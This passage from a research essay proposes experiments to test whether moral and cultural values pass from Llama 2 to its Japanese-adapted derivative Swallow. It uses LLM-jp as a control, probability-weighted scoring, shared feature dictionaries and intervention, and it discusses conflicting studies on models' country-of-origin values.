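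Studies comparing models by country of origin give conflicting results. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) finds that American and Chinese models reflect the values of the countries where they were developed, and that changing the prompt language generally makes no significant difference. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), which uses a questionnaire on moral principles and the World Values Survey, reports that American values persist in Chinese models. Neither result shows what a model inherits through its weights, because developers in the two countries use different pretraining text and also tune their models differently afterward.

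The choice of questions may explain part of the conflict. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Their answers to general value questionnaires only weakly predicted which values they put first in specific situations, and their priorities could reverse from one topic to another. People with different priorities could also give similar answers. Questionnaires may be no better at predicting how models judge specific cases. A derivative could match its base on general statements about family but give different advice about an elderly parent.

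### An experiment that would test inheritance

A convincing experiment would measure values in a base model, find the features that produce them, and check whether the same features still produce them in the derivative. It would also need a model in the same language as the derivative but with a different origin. Llama 2 13B, Swallow 13B and LLM-jp are a convenient set because they match in size and number of layers, and LLM-jp doesn't descend from Llama 2. A copy of Llama 2 trained further on English would serve as a control.

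Researchers should first compare the models' judgments on specific dilemmas in both languages. All the models would need the same brief instruction tuning on examples with no moral or political content. If LLM-jp and Llama 2 made the same judgments, it would be hard to tell whether Swallow had inherited its judgments from Llama 2.

Christian and colleagues offer a way to compare the models before any instruction tuning. For each possible next word, they weight the change in its log probability by how likely the word is:

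score = ½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

Here p and q are the word's probabilities in the two models. Suppose Llama 2 gives "freedom" a probability of 0.10 as the greatest thing ever and Swallow gives it 0.30. The score is then 0.2 × 1.10, or 0.22. A nonsense word that rises from one in a million to three in a million has the same ratio but a score near zero, so it doesn't distort the comparison. The method is easiest to apply in English, where Swallow and Llama 2 divide most text into the same tokens.

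The next step is to find the features behind Llama 2's moral judgments. Researchers could write pairs of dilemmas that differ in one morally relevant detail, such as whether someone breaks a promise, and look for features that respond to that detail. They should search every layer, because searching only the middle layers would assume that the features are there, which is the assumption that most needs testing. They would then strengthen or weaken each candidate feature and see whether the model judges new dilemmas differently. If the model also gets worse at factual questions or reading, the feature probably isn't specific to moral judgment.

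Some base models may be better suited to this search than others, because researchers can follow value features into a derivative only if they can reliably find them in the base model. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) checked seven effects related to values and political ideology. In Llama 3.1 8B, six went in the expected direction both before and after instruction tuning, and those six were larger afterward. In the base version of Mistral 7B, none went in the expected direction.

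A crosscoder learns one set of features for two models, so it is well suited to following features from Llama 2 into Swallow. Adding LLM-jp is harder because it has a different vocabulary and unrelated weights. The method in *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) may help. It trains a single dictionary of features on small models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. To handle their different tokenizers, it extends each model's run of tokens until all the runs cover the same piece of text. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much of the variation in the models' states as separate dictionaries did.

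They can also attach a new model while keeping the dictionary fixed. This would be risky here because a dictionary learned only from Llama 2 could describe Swallow only in terms of Llama 2's features and would miss anything new. Training the dictionary on all the models together would be safer. But the training encourages features to agree across models, so agreement in the dictionary doesn't prove that the models use a feature in the same way.

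Only intervention can show that. Researchers could strengthen a feature by the same relative amount in each model and compare how the judgments change. They could also replace the feature's value in Swallow with its value in Llama 2 on the same dilemma, to see whether Swallow's answer moves towards Llama 2's. Restoring Llama 2's weights in groups of early, middle and late layers would then help show which changes had altered the judgments. The results would suggest different explanations:

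| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The feature has the same effect in Llama 2 and Swallow but not in LLM-jp, and Swallow's judgments are closer to Llama 2's than LLM-jp's are | Swallow inherited the judgments from Llama 2 |
| The feature has the same effect in all three models | The models learned it from similar text, or it is common to most language models |
| The feature has the same effect in Llama 2 and Swallow, but Swallow's judgments resemble LLM-jp's | The feature survived, but other changes outweigh it |
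| Strengthening the feature has no effect in Swallow | Adaptation removed the feature or changed how the model represents it |

LLM-jp isn't an ideal comparison, because half of its training text was in English and it may have learned English-language norms independently. Researchers could avoid this problem by adapting both Llama and Qwen to Japanese with the same text and settings, then comparing the two derivatives with each other and with both base models. If lineage determines values, each derivative should remain closer to its own base model than to the other. If the Japanese text determines them, the derivatives should be more alike than their base models were.
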